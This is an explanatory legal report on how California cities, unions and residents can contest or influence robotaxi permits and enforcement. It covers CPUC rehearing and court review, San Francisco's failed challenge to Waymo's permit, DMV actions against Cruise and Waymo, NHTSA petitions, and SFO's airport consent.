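Article III does not bind state courts. California's constitution has no equivalent of the "cases" and "controversies" limit, and the legislature largely decides who may sue. Under the Government Code, any "interested person" can ask a court to rule on whether a state regulation is valid, including the DMV's rules for driverless vehicles. To challenge an official's decision, such as a DMV permit, a plaintiff normally needs a direct interest in the result. Courts can waive that requirement when the public has a strong interest in making an official perform a clear legal duty.

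A general safety concern, which was not enough to give Public Citizen standing, might therefore get a resident into court in California. The resident would still have to identify a duty that the DMV had failed to perform, which is harder than showing that the permit was unwise.

CPUC decisions are the exception, because mainly parties to the proceeding can seek rehearing and then go to court. San Francisco had sought rehearing of Waymo's first driverless permit, and the state appeals court ruled on whether the permit was justified instead of dismissing the city's case.

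Agencies can also be more open than courts. The CPUC's complaint statute covers individuals, labor organizations and cities, among others, but standing was still disputed when the SEIU complained about children riding alone in Waymos. In Massachusetts, any ten people can intervene in a state agency's case where environmental damage is at issue without each showing a special injury, though intervening this way doesn't guarantee them an appeal.

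State courts can't set aside an FAA or NHTSA approval, so none of this helps against a federal decision. For state permits, the legislature could give cities the right to take part in the DMV's decisions and appeal them. That would be a smaller change than the local control San Diego's council asked for in September 2026, and the state would still make the final decision.

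## Rehearing and court review of an approval

San Francisco easily got a court to hear its case against Waymo's first driverless permit, but it lost 17 months after the commissioners approved the permit. Waymo could charge for rides during that whole period. The city lost partly because of the 2020 Deployment Decision, which it had contested on only one ground.

### From a CPUC decision to a courtroom

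The Public Utilities Code sets the order of steps, and a challenger who misses one usually can't recover.

1. **Application for rehearing.** Section 1731 lets a party to the case apply on any matter that the commission decided in it, as Justia's *Public Utilities Code Section 1731-1736* (2010) sets out. The deadline is 30 days from the day the commission mails the decision. Under section 1732, the application must state every ground on which the decision is unlawful, because a court will not consider any other.
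2. **Motion for a stay.** This is optional and asks the commission to pause its own decision. The commission considers whether the applicant faces serious or irreparable harm, whether it is likely to win, how that harm compares with the harm a pause would do to others, and anything else relevant to the case.
3. **The commission's answer.** It can grant a rehearing, deny one, or correct the decision and deny one. Under section 1733, an applicant who has heard nothing after 60 days can generally treat the silence as a denial.
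4. **Petition to a court.** An aggrieved party has 30 days from the denial to petition the Court of Appeal or the state Supreme Court, according to Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 1756*. Section 1759 keeps every other state court out, so a city can't ask its local judge for an injunction against a CPUC permit.

A party that does not apply for rehearing on time gives up its right to go to court, according to *Public and Administrative Law 2025*, a guide for practitioners (Sheriff, O'Hara and colleagues, 2025).

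Objectors can rarely use the automatic pause in the commission's Rule 16.1. The rule, as reproduced in the California Code of Regulations' *Application for Rehearing*, suspends an order for up to 60 days if someone applies for rehearing at least ten days before the order takes effect. But section 1731 lets the commission make a decision effective on or before the day it is issued.

The Court of Appeal doesn't have to take the case. If a petition makes no convincing argument, the judges can deny it without a hearing or a written opinion, and that denial counts as a ruling on the merits. If they do take the case, they work from the commission's record and can't hear new witnesses. San Mateo County worried about this limit when it sought rehearing of the approval of Waymo's expansion. In *County of San Mateo's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19150* (2024), it argued that protesters who had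 had little chance to present evidence would be worse off on appeal than San Francisco.

How closely the court looks at the facts depends on the type of decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Supreme Court Dials Back Deference* (2025) explains that section 1757 of the code covers complaints, enforcement, and licensing or rate decisions about particular companies, and lets a court ask whether substantial evidence supports the commission's findings. Section 1757.1 covers most other decisions, including general rules, and omits that test. A permit for one company should fall under section 1757, so a challenger can attack the evidence behind a permit more directly than the evidence behind a rule.

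### San Francisco's 523 days

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | August 10, 2023 | The commissioners approve Waymo's permit |
| 6 or 7 | August 16 or 17 | The city asks the commission for a stay |
| 32 | September 11 | The city applies for rehearing |
| 91 | November 9 | The commission revises its resolution and denies both requests |
| About 120 | December | The city petitions the Court of Appeal |
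| 204 | March 1, 2024 | CPUC staff let Waymo expand to Los Angeles and the Peninsula |
| 467 | November 19 | The court hears argument |
| 523 | January 14, 2025 | The court upholds the permit |

SFCTA dates the stay motions August 16, and SFMTA dates them August 17. There were two, one for Waymo's permit and one for Cruise's.

The city asked the commission to stay Waymo's permit, preserving the status quo until it ruled on rehearing. The commission took 12 weeks to answer this urgent request, and the delay had the same effect as an immediate refusal. By then the DMV had suspended the permits of Waymo's rival, Cruise, after a serious crash. Yuan (2023), in *Waymo defeats challenge to California permission for San Franciso robotaxi services*, reported both that Waymo had defeated the attempt to pause its service and that Cruise's cars were off the road.

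The city filed its rehearing application with the commission on the last possible day. The resolution was dated August 11, and the thirtieth day after that was a Sunday. The commission denied the application 59 days later, one day before the city could have treated the lack of a decision as a denial.

Applying for rehearing has a disadvantage for the challenger, because it shows the commission which parts of the decision need repair before a court sees them. The commission revised its resolution on Waymo's San Francisco permit while refusing to rehear it, and did the same in 2024 with the resolution San Mateo County had challenged. A city can't avoid this by saving its best argument for court, because section 1732 would bar the city from raising it there.

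#### The separate environmental petition

San Francisco also argued that the commission should have studied the permit's environmental effects under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA). Section 21168.6 of the Public Resources Code, an unusual provision, allows only the state Supreme Court to hear CEQA suits against the CPUC. This is why San Mateo County listed two San Francisco cases in July 2024, one in each court.

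The Supreme Court has published no opinion on the environmental petition, and the permit stayed in force. The court most likely denied the petition without explanation, as it does with most petitions, but press coverage focused on the other case and did not report the outcome of this one. No court gave a reasoned answer to the environmental argument the city had been making since 2020.

### What the Court of Appeal decided

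At the hearing, San Francisco's lawyers said of Waymo's permit that "there are no guardrails," according to *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval* (Atkins, 2024). In *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*, three justices rejected each of the city's arguments. Perkins Coie's summary sets out their reasons.

The city's main complaint was that the commission had considered only passengers' safety and ignored everyone else on the street. The court answered that the commission had made that policy choice in 2020 because the DMV had its own legal duty to judge road safety and had carried it out. The DMV's knowledge of the subject "far eclipse[d]" the commission's, so relying on it was reasonable. The court added that neither the city nor anyone else had challenged the 2020 decision, and that the commission did not have to reopen it when Waymo applied.

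The city also argued that an advice letter was the wrong procedure for such a controversial permit. The court called this an "uphill battle." The commission sets its own procedures, and judges step in only if it has plainly abused that power or unreasonably misread its governing statutes. The 2020 decision had called for a Tier 3 advice letter, and Waymo had filed one.

The court reviewed the evidence under its reasonable-person test, accepting the finding that Waymo had a good safety record and rejecting the city's crash-rate estimate. The city also argued that traffic violations proved Waymo did not meet the permit's terms. The court answered that the commission denies or revokes a passenger permit only for "repeated or egregious violations," and that the city had shown a few isolated ones.

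### Had nobody challenged the 2020 decision?

The court's remark seems at odds with the record, because San Francisco's transport agency and the county transportation authority applied for rehearing of that decision on December 23, 2020. Their application argued only that the commission had skipped environmental review. It didn't object to advice letters, the absence of limits on fleet size, or leaving road safety to the DMV. Under section 1732, the city could not have raised those points in court even if it had sued in 2021.

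The city's environmental argument was serious. The commission had skipped the review because nobody had shown that its decision would physically change the environment, and because the decision only extended an existing pilot program. The city answered that the pilot had not allowed fares, and it cited companies' own comments that the ban on fares was the main obstacle to the service. Lifting the ban, it argued, should therefore put more cars on the road. As evidence of what might follow, it pointed to Uber and Lyft, which accounted for 47 percent of the growth in driving in San Francisco between 2010 and 2016.

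The city asked only for edits that would label the new program a temporary phase for gathering information, which CEQA exempts, and require a full review before any later phase. The edits would have left the companies' duties unchanged, and the city said that permits could still be issued in the meantime. If the commission had agreed, Waymo could probably still have obtained its 2023 permit on the same terms, but the city would have had a legal claim to an environmental study before the program grew.

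The commission modified its decision in May 2021 without giving the city that study. The city then had 30 days to go to court, but evidently didn't. That period ended almost five months before Cruise filed the first application under the new rules. The hardest part of the ruling for cities is that they have to sue over general terms before they have seen any driverless taxis operate under them. By San Francisco's own account, the problem it cared about most by 2023, cars blocking traffic, arose after 2020.

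An earlier suit might not have succeeded. In 2021 the city had no cases of blocked fire engines to show a judge, and the commission would have said it was too early to tell. But the ruling treats silence at that stage as acceptance, so a party that opposes a general rule should raise every objection in its rehearing application, even those that seem premature.

### The 2025 change in how courts review the CPUC

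Seven months after San Francisco lost, the California Supreme Court changed the rules for court review of commission decisions in *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com* (2025), a case about rooftop solar panels. In 2022 the commission had sharply cut what utilities pay customers for the power their panels send to the grid. Environmental groups argued that the cut violated a statute telling the commission to base the payments on the costs and benefits of renewable power. The Court of Appeal upheld the cut in 2023, relying on a 1968 case, *Greyhound*. Under *Greyhound*, courts accepted the commission's reading of the Public Utilities Code unless it bore no reasonable relation to the statute's purposes and language.

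The California Supreme Court unanimously held that the *Greyhound* test no longer applies to most commission decisions. *Greyhound* had rested on an old law that told courts to uphold the commission if it had "regularly pursued its authority." The legislature widened judicial review between 1996 and 2000, so judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. They still give weight to the commission's reading, depending on how much expertise and care went into it. Downey Brand's *California Supreme Court Overrules Chevron-Like Deference for Review of Decisions* (2025) notes that courts will now review the CPUC's interpretations as they do those of other state agencies in most cases. The change covers transportation as well as energy, according to Stoel Rives' *The California Supreme Court Addresses Standard of Review*, while the old test still applies to water companies.

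The new test applies only where a decision turns on the meaning of a statute, and that sorts San Francisco's arguments fairly cleanly.

The public safety argument gains the most. Under section 5352 of the code, the law on charter carriers, which covers robotaxis, exists in part to avoid unnecessary congestion and to "promote carrier and public safety through its safety enforcement regulations." San Mateo County argued that safety was a legal mandate the commission could not hand to the DMV. In January 2025 the court treated the division of labor between the two agencies as a reasonable policy choice. A court today would first have to decide for itself whether section 5352 allows that division.

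The city would probably still lose, though not as easily. The sentence describes the purposes of a whole chapter of the code, and courts seldom find specific duties in such statements. It also lets the commission choose its own regulations, and the Vehicle Code much more plainly makes the DMV responsible for road safety. A better, narrower argument is that the commission may rely on the DMV for how the cars drive but can't decline to consider harms, such as delayed trolleys, that the DMV hasn't examined either. That argument would require proof of what the DMV did and didn't examine.

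The 2025 case helps the advice letter argument only a little, because it was about statutes and the city relied mainly on the commission's own General Order 96-B. It doesn't help the arguments about evidence, because Section 1757 still forbids a court to substitute its own view of the facts.

The 2025 ruling changes nothing for CEQA, because courts were already deciding for themselves what counts as a "project" under that law. CEQA challenges are difficult because an approval needs review only if the agency has the power to shape the project in response to environmental concerns, as the Supreme Court said in a 2020 case that San Francisco cited. CPUC staff say they only compare a safety plan with a list of topics. If so, the same narrow check that defeats protests probably also means that an expansion permit needs no environmental review. San Mateo County argued that staff had used judgment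 in finding Waymo's plan "reasonable", but the commission was not persuaded. The commission plainly did use judgment when it wrote its own 2020 decision, so the environmental argument belonged there, but the time to take it to court had passed.

The solar groups won the argument about deference but still lost their case. The Supreme Court sent the case back without ruling on the payment cut. On March 9, 2026, the Court of Appeal applied its independent judgment and upheld the commission again, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2026). One case can't show how often the new test will matter.

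#### The rules the commission adopted in December 2026

San Francisco can't reopen its own case. The next opportunity is to challenge the robotaxi rules that the commissioners reportedly adopted on December 3, 2026. If the commission mailed the order that day, rehearing applications are due on Monday, January 4, 2027, because the thirtieth day is a Saturday. A later mailing date would extend the deadline.

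Only parties to the rulemaking can apply for rehearing. They could usefully check the final text for requests that the commission refused without giving a reason. Baker's September draft, for example, gave no reason for refusing the SEIU's proposal that local agencies approve a suspended company's return. An objection to the whole division of labor with the DMV would be harder to raise, because Section 1731 allows rehearing only of matters the commission decided in the case, and the commission could reply that it settled that division in 2020.

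After losing in court, San Francisco also seems to have turned away from contesting individual permits. None of the five filings that SFMTA lists since the ruling contests a company's permit. When Waymo asked to expand to San José, ten weeks after the ruling, the CPUC received no protests. The ruling may have discouraged objectors, or the cities in the expanded service area may have wanted the service.

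### Federal agencies after *Loper Bright* and *Seven County*

Someone contesting a federal approval usually goes straight to court without applying for rehearing, but the statutory deadlines are short, at 60 days for an FAA order and 59 days for a NHTSA safety standard. A suit over a NHTSA exemption would probably go to a federal district court under the general law on agency decisions, with a six-year deadline. Of two recent Supreme Court decisions on how closely courts should review agency decisions, one supports closer review and the other supports more deference.

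For forty years, under a case called *Chevron*, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Judges now decide what the statute means, though the agency's reasoning can still persuade them. Where Congress has given an agency discretion, judges check only that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and used it reasonably.

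That last point matters most for robotaxis. The vehicle safety law lets NHTSA grant exemptions on the terms it considers appropriate, so a union that challenges the terms for Zoox as too weak is attacking a choice that Congress left to the agency. *Loper Bright* would help more against NHTSA's statement that it has no authority to demand a higher level of safety from an exempted vehicle, because that is an interpretation of the law. Even there the agency has a fair case, since the statutory test is whether the vehicle is at least as safe as a compliant one.

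Companies can use the decision too. Zoox could argue that nothing in the statute lets NHTSA require the company's remote assistants to work in the United States. If courts read NHTSA's powers narrowly, the conditions that unions and cities ask for will be among the first at risk.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) made it harder for local governments to overturn an approval by challenging its environmental study. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. Eagle County, Colorado, which many of the trains would pass through, sued with environmental groups. An appeals court set the approval aside because the study had not fully covered the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. The majority said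 that courts must give agencies substantial deference on the scope of such a study, and that an agency need not examine the effects of separate projects that it doesn't regulate.

The FAA still has to study drone noise because it is a direct effect of the flights the agency approves. But a court will now almost certainly defer to the kinds of choices that worked against College Station, such as averaging the sound over 24 hours. The majority added that a flaw in a study doesn't always justify canceling the approval, particularly if there is no reason to think that fixing it would have changed the agency's decision. A neighbor would have a stronger case by showing that the FAA skipped a required review entirely, or that its own numbers contradict its conclusion.

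### What a winner gets

Section 1758 of the Public Utilities Code requires the court to affirm the commission's decision or set it aside. The judges can't add a fleet cap or reduce the service area. If the court sets the decision aside, the commission can take the case up again and approve the same permit with better reasons.

San Francisco's suit put Waymo's permit in jeopardy, according to Wessling's *San Francisco files lawsuit to pump brakes on robotaxis* (2024). Boing Boing's *San Francisco sues the California Public Utilities Commission* (2024) quoted the Washington Post as saying that a win for the city could force Waymo to roll back its expansion until the state rethought its rules, though the experts the Post consulted doubted that the city would get that far.

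A win in court would have hurt Waymo but not taken its cars off the streets, because the DMV's permit was not before the court and Waymo also held a CPUC pilot permit that allowed free driverless rides. Waymo would probably have stopped charging and kept driving while the commission reconsidered. The bigger risk was to its expansion. San Mateo County argued that the approval for Los Angeles and the Peninsula depended on the San Francisco permit and would be invalid without it.

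Federal courts also usually send a faulty decision back to the agency, and they sometimes leave it in force while the agency fixes it. The results vary. After Public Citizen won its first tire-pressure case in 2003, NHTSA wrote a new rule that the group also thought too weak. Insurance companies did better with *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). NHTSA had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Supreme Court held that it had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The government could have kept its decision by explaining it better, but in 1984 it brought the requirement back, with an escape clause that would have canceled it if enough states made drivers wear seat belts.

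## Complaints and enforcement after approval

On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, six days after three of them drove into a construction closure. No protest, comment or lawsuit had ever led to the company losing access to that much road. Regulators keep their power over a service after they approve it, and outsiders can bring them new evidence at any time. The ways of doing so differ mainly in whether anyone has to respond.

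| Route | Who may use it | Must the agency answer? | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal complaint to the CPUC | People and organizations that allege a violation, if they have standing | Yes, with a written decision | Fines or a suspended permit |
| Petition to modify a CPUC decision or start a rulemaking | Any affected or interested person | Yes | A changed rule |
| Incident report to the DMV | Anyone | No | A restricted or suspended permit |
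| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer who sees the violation | No, but the company must pass it to the DMV | Evidence for the DMV |
| Defect petition to NHTSA | Any interested person | Yes, though often late | A recall |

### The union's complaint about children riding alone

A formal complaint accuses a company of breaking an existing law or commission order. On March 27, 2026, the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and three of its locals filed one against Waymo over minors who had ridden alone. The 2020 Deployment Decision requires robotaxi companies to ensure that only adults can charter their cars.

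According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), the union alleges a competitive injury to members who drive for companies like Uber and Lyft, and safety risks to both members and their children. It wants the commission to fine Waymo, add requirements to its driverless service and suspend its permit.

Waymo answered on May 28. It admitted that unaccompanied minors had used its service but denied that this broke the rule, which it reads as limiting only who may charter a car. On that reading, a parent can book a ride for a 14-year-old to take alone. Waymo's argument is reasonable given the rule's wording. The union could reply that a teenager who orders a car on a parent's account is the one chartering it, but it would need evidence of who ordered the rides.

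Waymo also raised "unclean hands," a defense against complainants who have done the same thing. It said ride-hailing drivers have a record of carrying unaccompanied minors in violation of the commission's rules. This especially weakens the claim of competitive injury, because a driver who isn't allowed to accept a fare can't easily claim injury when a rival takes it.

The union must prove its facts by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each is more likely true than not, and Waymo must prove its defenses by the same standard. Since Waymo admits the rides took place, the case may depend mostly on what the rule means. Waymo argued that no material facts were in dispute and no hearing was necessary. The union wanted a hearing on whether Waymo had taken all reasonable measures to prevent such rides.

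The union's standing is still unresolved. Commissioner Christine Harada, who oversees the case, listed it as the first issue, asking whether the union had shown injury to "identifiable members." As in federal court, the safest course is to name affected drivers and document their lost fares from the start.

Even if the union wins, it will probably get less than it asked for. The commission can order refunds to customers who were overcharged, but the drivers' injury is not an overcharge. Any fine would go to the state. The commission also can't write new requirements for driverless service in a complaint case, because such a case decides whether someone broke an existing rule. New rules have to come from a proceeding that sets policy, and Harada listed three ways to seek them: a petition for rulemaking, a petition to modify a decision, or participation in an open rulemaking.

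Suspension is the remaining option. In San Francisco's case, the state appeals court noted that the commission revokes permits only for "repeated or egregious violations." Waymo's admission could help the union show repeated violations, but only if the rides were violations.

The rulemaking may settle the issue before the complaint does. On April 14, 18 days after the union filed its complaint, Commissioner Matthew Baker included in the rulemaking the question of what else a robotaxi company should need before carrying unaccompanied minors. The complaint may have encouraged him, but his memo followed a January conference, and he may have planned to include the question anyway. If the commission permits such rides on certain terms, the complaint will matter mainly for past rides.

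Harada's schedule reserved November 19 for an evidentiary hearing if Judge Leah Goldberg found one necessary after an October 28 status conference. It is unclear whether the hearing took place. Opening briefs are due December 7 and reply briefs December 23. Goldberg then has 60 days to decide, so a ruling could come as late as February 2027, almost eleven months after the complaint. So far, the result is at most "information released," because Waymo had to respond to the allegation in a formal answer.

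The complaint gave the union two advantages over a permit protest. The union could seek evidence from Waymo through discovery until September 30. The commission also bans private contact with decision-makers in complaint cases, so Waymo can't privately lobby the commissioners about this one as it can about the rulemaking. A city could also file a complaint about blocked streets if it found that a company had broken an existing order, for example by leaving stalled cars out of its quarterly reports.

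### Petitions to change the rule

A petition is better for someone who objects to the rule itself. Under Rule 16.4, the union could ask the commission to replace the limit on who may charter a robotaxi with a ban on carrying minors alone. The petition would have to include the exact wording of the change and support any new facts with a sworn statement. The existing decision would stay in effect while the commission considered the petition.

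A petitioner can cite incidents to explain why it didn't raise the issue earlier. If robotaxis had repeatedly blocked a transit agency's trolleys, the agency could attach its incident log and ask the commission to make the passenger safety plan cover robotaxis stopping on rail tracks.

A petition for a new rulemaking under Rule 6.3 is less promising for now, because the rule's 12-month bar probably blocks petitions until December 2027 on the issues the commission settled in December 2026.

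### Reporting an incident to the DMV

Reporting an incident to the California DMV is easier than either CPUC route, because the person reporting it needs no standing, lawyer or particular legal argument. Under *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules the DMV adopted in April 2026, a credible report from a public agency or a member of the public can lead the department to send the company a Preliminary Information Notice, as can a post on a public platform.

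The company must make a good-faith effort to provide the information requested in the notice, which can include video, the software version and a list of every similar incident. The DMV can set a shorter deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. If the company doesn't respond or gives misleading information, the DMV may suspend its permit for that reason alone. A resident's phone video could therefore lead the DMV to obtain data that San Francisco spent years trying to get.

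The weakness is that the DMV decides whether to do any of this. The rules give the person who reported the incident no right to receive a reply, see the company's answer or appeal. A useful report would include the license plate, exact time and place, and original footage. It would also ask the DMV to request a list of similar incidents, because a pattern is harder to dismiss than a single incident.

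If the DMV finds a problem, it can restrict where and when the cars operate, require a test driver, or suspend the permit. It normally gives 30 days' notice of a suspension. If a hazard is imminent, it can act at once. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The rules give only the company a right to this hearing.

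Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and a company whose cars enter it anyway may face restrictions or suspension, according to the California DMV. A fire chief who closes an area and logs each breach will have evidence of clear violations, which is stronger than general complaints about blocked fire engines.

### Police notices under AB 1777

San Francisco told the CPUC in 2023 that its officers could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation. AB 1777, a 2024 state law, partly fixes this. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees an apparent violation of the Vehicle Code, or of a local traffic ordinance adopted under it, can issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving was dangerous.

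The notice carries no fine. An earlier version of the bill would have made manufacturers liable through the traffic courts, but the Judicial Council of California (2024), the courts' policymaking body, opposed it and called that approach not "operationally viable." Under the final law, the notices mainly serve as data for the DMV. The bill's author, Assemblymember Phil Ting, expected the DMV to adjust permits once it had enough notices, according to the California Assembly Democratic Caucus (2024).

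California Vehicle Code section 38752 also protects companies. A notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the company can contest the notice.

A police officer has to see the violation to issue a notice, so a trolley driver's report isn't enough. San Diego's transit agency would need an arrangement with the police to send an officer while the car is still on the tracks. Even then, the DMV would decide what to do with the notice.

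### Asking NHTSA to investigate a defect

Federal law lets any interested person petition NHTSA to decide whether a vehicle has a safety defect. The petitioner need not own the vehicle or have been hurt by it. The petition must state the facts and briefly describe the requested order, usually a recall. NHTSA has 120 days to grant or deny the petition and must publish its reasons for a denial. If it grants the petition, it opens an investigation, which may end in a recall.

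NHTSA doesn't always meet the deadline for deciding petitions. It took until January 2021 to deny a 2019 petition about sudden acceleration in Teslas, concluding that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Petitioners have little recourse, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988) that courts can't review such denials.

A defect must also create an unreasonable risk of a crash or injury. Cars that drive into work zones create such a risk, but a car that only delays a trolley probably doesn't.

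Local bodies can sometimes get NHTSA's attention without a petition. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses, using cameras on the buses. NHTSA had already opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta, and it asked Waymo about the Austin cases. Waymo recalled its software that December. The district had evidence that nobody else was collecting, and the danger to children was obvious.

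While a federal recall of an automated driving system is open, the DMV can also immediately suspend the state permit for the vehicles covered by the recall. Someone who persuades NHTSA to act therefore also gives the DMV a reason to suspend the permit.

### How the DMV acted against Cruise and Waymo

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | A car dragged an injured pedestrian on October 2 | Three cars entered a closed work zone on November 5; another tried to pass police on November 6 |
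| Who brought it to light | Cruise reported the crash; another government agency told the DMV about the dragging | Police and a driver's video for November 6; the DMV's public statement names no source for November 5 |
| DMV action | Suspended both driverless permits on October 24 | Barred driverless cars from freeways on November 11 |
| Time taken | 22 days | 6 days, or 177 from similar incidents in May |
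| To resume | Show that it has fixed the problems | Show that its cars can safely handle work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations |

**Cruise.** A human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met with the DMV the next day and, according to the DMV, showed a video that ended at the first stop. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another agency. It received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's permits 11 days later. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection but had not mentioned the dragging.

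The DMV's stated reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The California Assembly Transportation Committee lists Cruise as having lost both driverless permits.

Waymo's freeway problem had surfaced months before the ban. On May 18, 2026, Waymos drove into construction zones on Bay Area freeways. Elliot Slade, a passenger, posted on May 19 that his car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from police (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). He repeated the account on television in June (ABC7, 2026, *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*). Waymo suspended freeway rides within days of the incidents. Its June recall report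 described more than a dozen of them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company updated its software and returned to freeways in late July.

Then three Waymos entered the closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Passenger video of the attempt drew more than 3.3 million views, and the Highway Patrol confirmed the incident, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Maxwell's local report, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (2026), instead dates the incident to November 10. If that is right, the DMV acted a day later.

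KQED's *Hazard to Public Safety* (2026) quotes department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman as saying that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after May 18. The repetition seems to have mattered to the department as much as the danger. Waymo emphasized that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and no vehicles had collided.

The public learned of the order on November 17, six days after it took effect. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California had no power to require Waymo to stop rides in those cities.

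The ban restricted Waymo less than the suspension restricted Cruise. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), and it can test on freeways with a specialist in the car, as Paoletto reported. Both actions rate "refused or narrowed" on the outcome scale.

### Do incidents move regulators more than objections?

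Enforcement after approval appears to have restricted driverless services more than protests beforehand. The CPUC approved all six driverless deployment requests, five of them over protests, while the DMV shut down Cruise's driverless service and Waymo's California freeway service within weeks of an incident. The CPUC approved Cruise's 2023 expansion over San Francisco's opposition, and 75 days later the DMV suspended the company's permits.

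But the comparison partly reflects the agencies' different jobs. When CPUC staff review an expansion, they check a document, while the DMV can act on any imminent hazard it finds. Freeways are the closest match, because the DMV banned Waymo from them two months after Baker's draft refused Los Angeles's request for extra driving experience on new types of road. The incidents had far more effect than the objection, but the DMV also had more power to respond.

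The comparison also leaves out the many incidents that led to no restriction. San Francisco had logged almost 600 by August 2023. The CPUC asked questions after robotaxis stalled in the December 2025 power outage, and the mayor called for changes after others got stuck at the July 4 fireworks, but Waymo still operates in the city. The DMV acted when people were in physical danger and the company had either withheld information or failed to fix the problem. Blocked trolleys rarely meet those conditions, so San Diego's transit agency is unlikely to get a similarly quick response to its main complaint.

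Some evidence supports the opposing view, that earlier protests built the record on which the DMV acted. In August 2023, eight days after the CPUC approved Cruise's expansion despite the fire department's objections, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. A Cruise car had collided with a fire engine the night before, but the DMV referred to several recent incidents, and San Francisco had been documenting such incidents for more than a year. The city's reports may well have made the DMV act sooner. The city's 2023 warning to the CPUC about a Waymo that stopped just short of an open trench is closer to the freeway problem, but there is no sign that the DMV used it.

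There is better evidence that objectors helped shape the DMV's powers. In 2023 the DMV could only ask Cruise to shrink its fleet, but the 2026 rules let it impose partial limits such as the freeway ban. San Francisco had sought similar limits from the CPUC, and local transportation agencies and consumer advocates attended the 2025 hearing on the DMV's rules, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. This doesn't prove that the objectors brought about the new power, because after Cruise the DMV had its own reasons to want an option short of full suspension.

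The DMV cited incidents, not protests, as its reasons for both actions. For Waymo, it pointed to the events of May 18, November 5 and November 6, and for Cruise, to the crash and the missing footage. Objections probably had some influence on what the DMV was able to do, but the incidents determined when it acted.

The DMV must lift the freeway ban once it concludes from Waymo's data that the problem is fixed. The rules give outsiders no formal role in that decision, but a city or a road workers' union can still send the DMV its own records of Waymos in work zones, including on surface streets. Those records could help the DMV check Waymo's account before deciding.

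## Legal rights of consent and consultation for local bodies

Waymo could not carry passengers at San Francisco International Airport (SFO) until the airport agreed. The airport could therefore block the service by withholding permission, without having to protest a permit and persuade a regulator to stop it. In some other countries, local bodies have a weaker right: the regulator must consult them but may decide against them.

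### How San Francisco's airport used its power

SFO's power came from the consent condition in the CPUC's rules. San Francisco owns the airport, which is outside its borders in San Mateo County, so the city could keep robotaxis out of the airport even though it had failed to get limits on them on its own streets.

The negotiations took more than three years and were "rocky," according to Hawkins, in *Waymo is finally starting passenger trips at SFO*. In March 2025 the airport let Waymo map its roads with people driving, on condition that the company share data and not use the cars to move freight. Mayor Daniel Lurie approved a pilot that September. International Airport Review's *San Francisco Airport approves Waymo autonomous passenger rides* describes its three phases:

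1. Waymo tested its cars with a trained specialist at the wheel.
2. Driverless cars carried Waymo employees and selected airport staff.
3. Paying customers could ride, from early 2026.

The airport also kept Waymo's cars away from the terminals. Pickups were to start at the Kiss & Fly lot, an AirTrain ride from the terminals, according to techyes' *Waymo sfo airport permit robotaxi*. In December 2026 riders still had to take the train to the rental car center to meet a Waymo, 驾驶美学 reports.

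These terms resemble the limits San Francisco asked the CPUC to impose in 2023, when the city proposed that a fleet on its streets grow in steps and stay out of the busiest area at first. The CPUC refused those limits. At the airport, the city got both a delay and added conditions without filing a protest.

Other differences between the two cases probably explain part of the result. By September 2025 Waymo had two more years of driving experience than when the CPUC voted, and the city had a new mayor who was friendlier to the industry. An airport also controls a small site with a few entrances, and it already issues permits to taxis, shuttles and ride-hail companies. Refusing Waymo kept it from one valuable destination, whereas a ban from the city's streets would have ended the service. A city with a veto over its streets would therefore face much more pressure from riders and the company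 to allow the service.

The airport also had reasons to agree. International Airport Review quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that airport access was one of riders' most common requests. Phoenix's city-owned airport also started Waymo at a train station away from the terminals, in 2022, and let it into the terminals later. Phased entry may simply be how airports deal with new vehicles, which makes it less likely that San Francisco's terms depended on one mayor.

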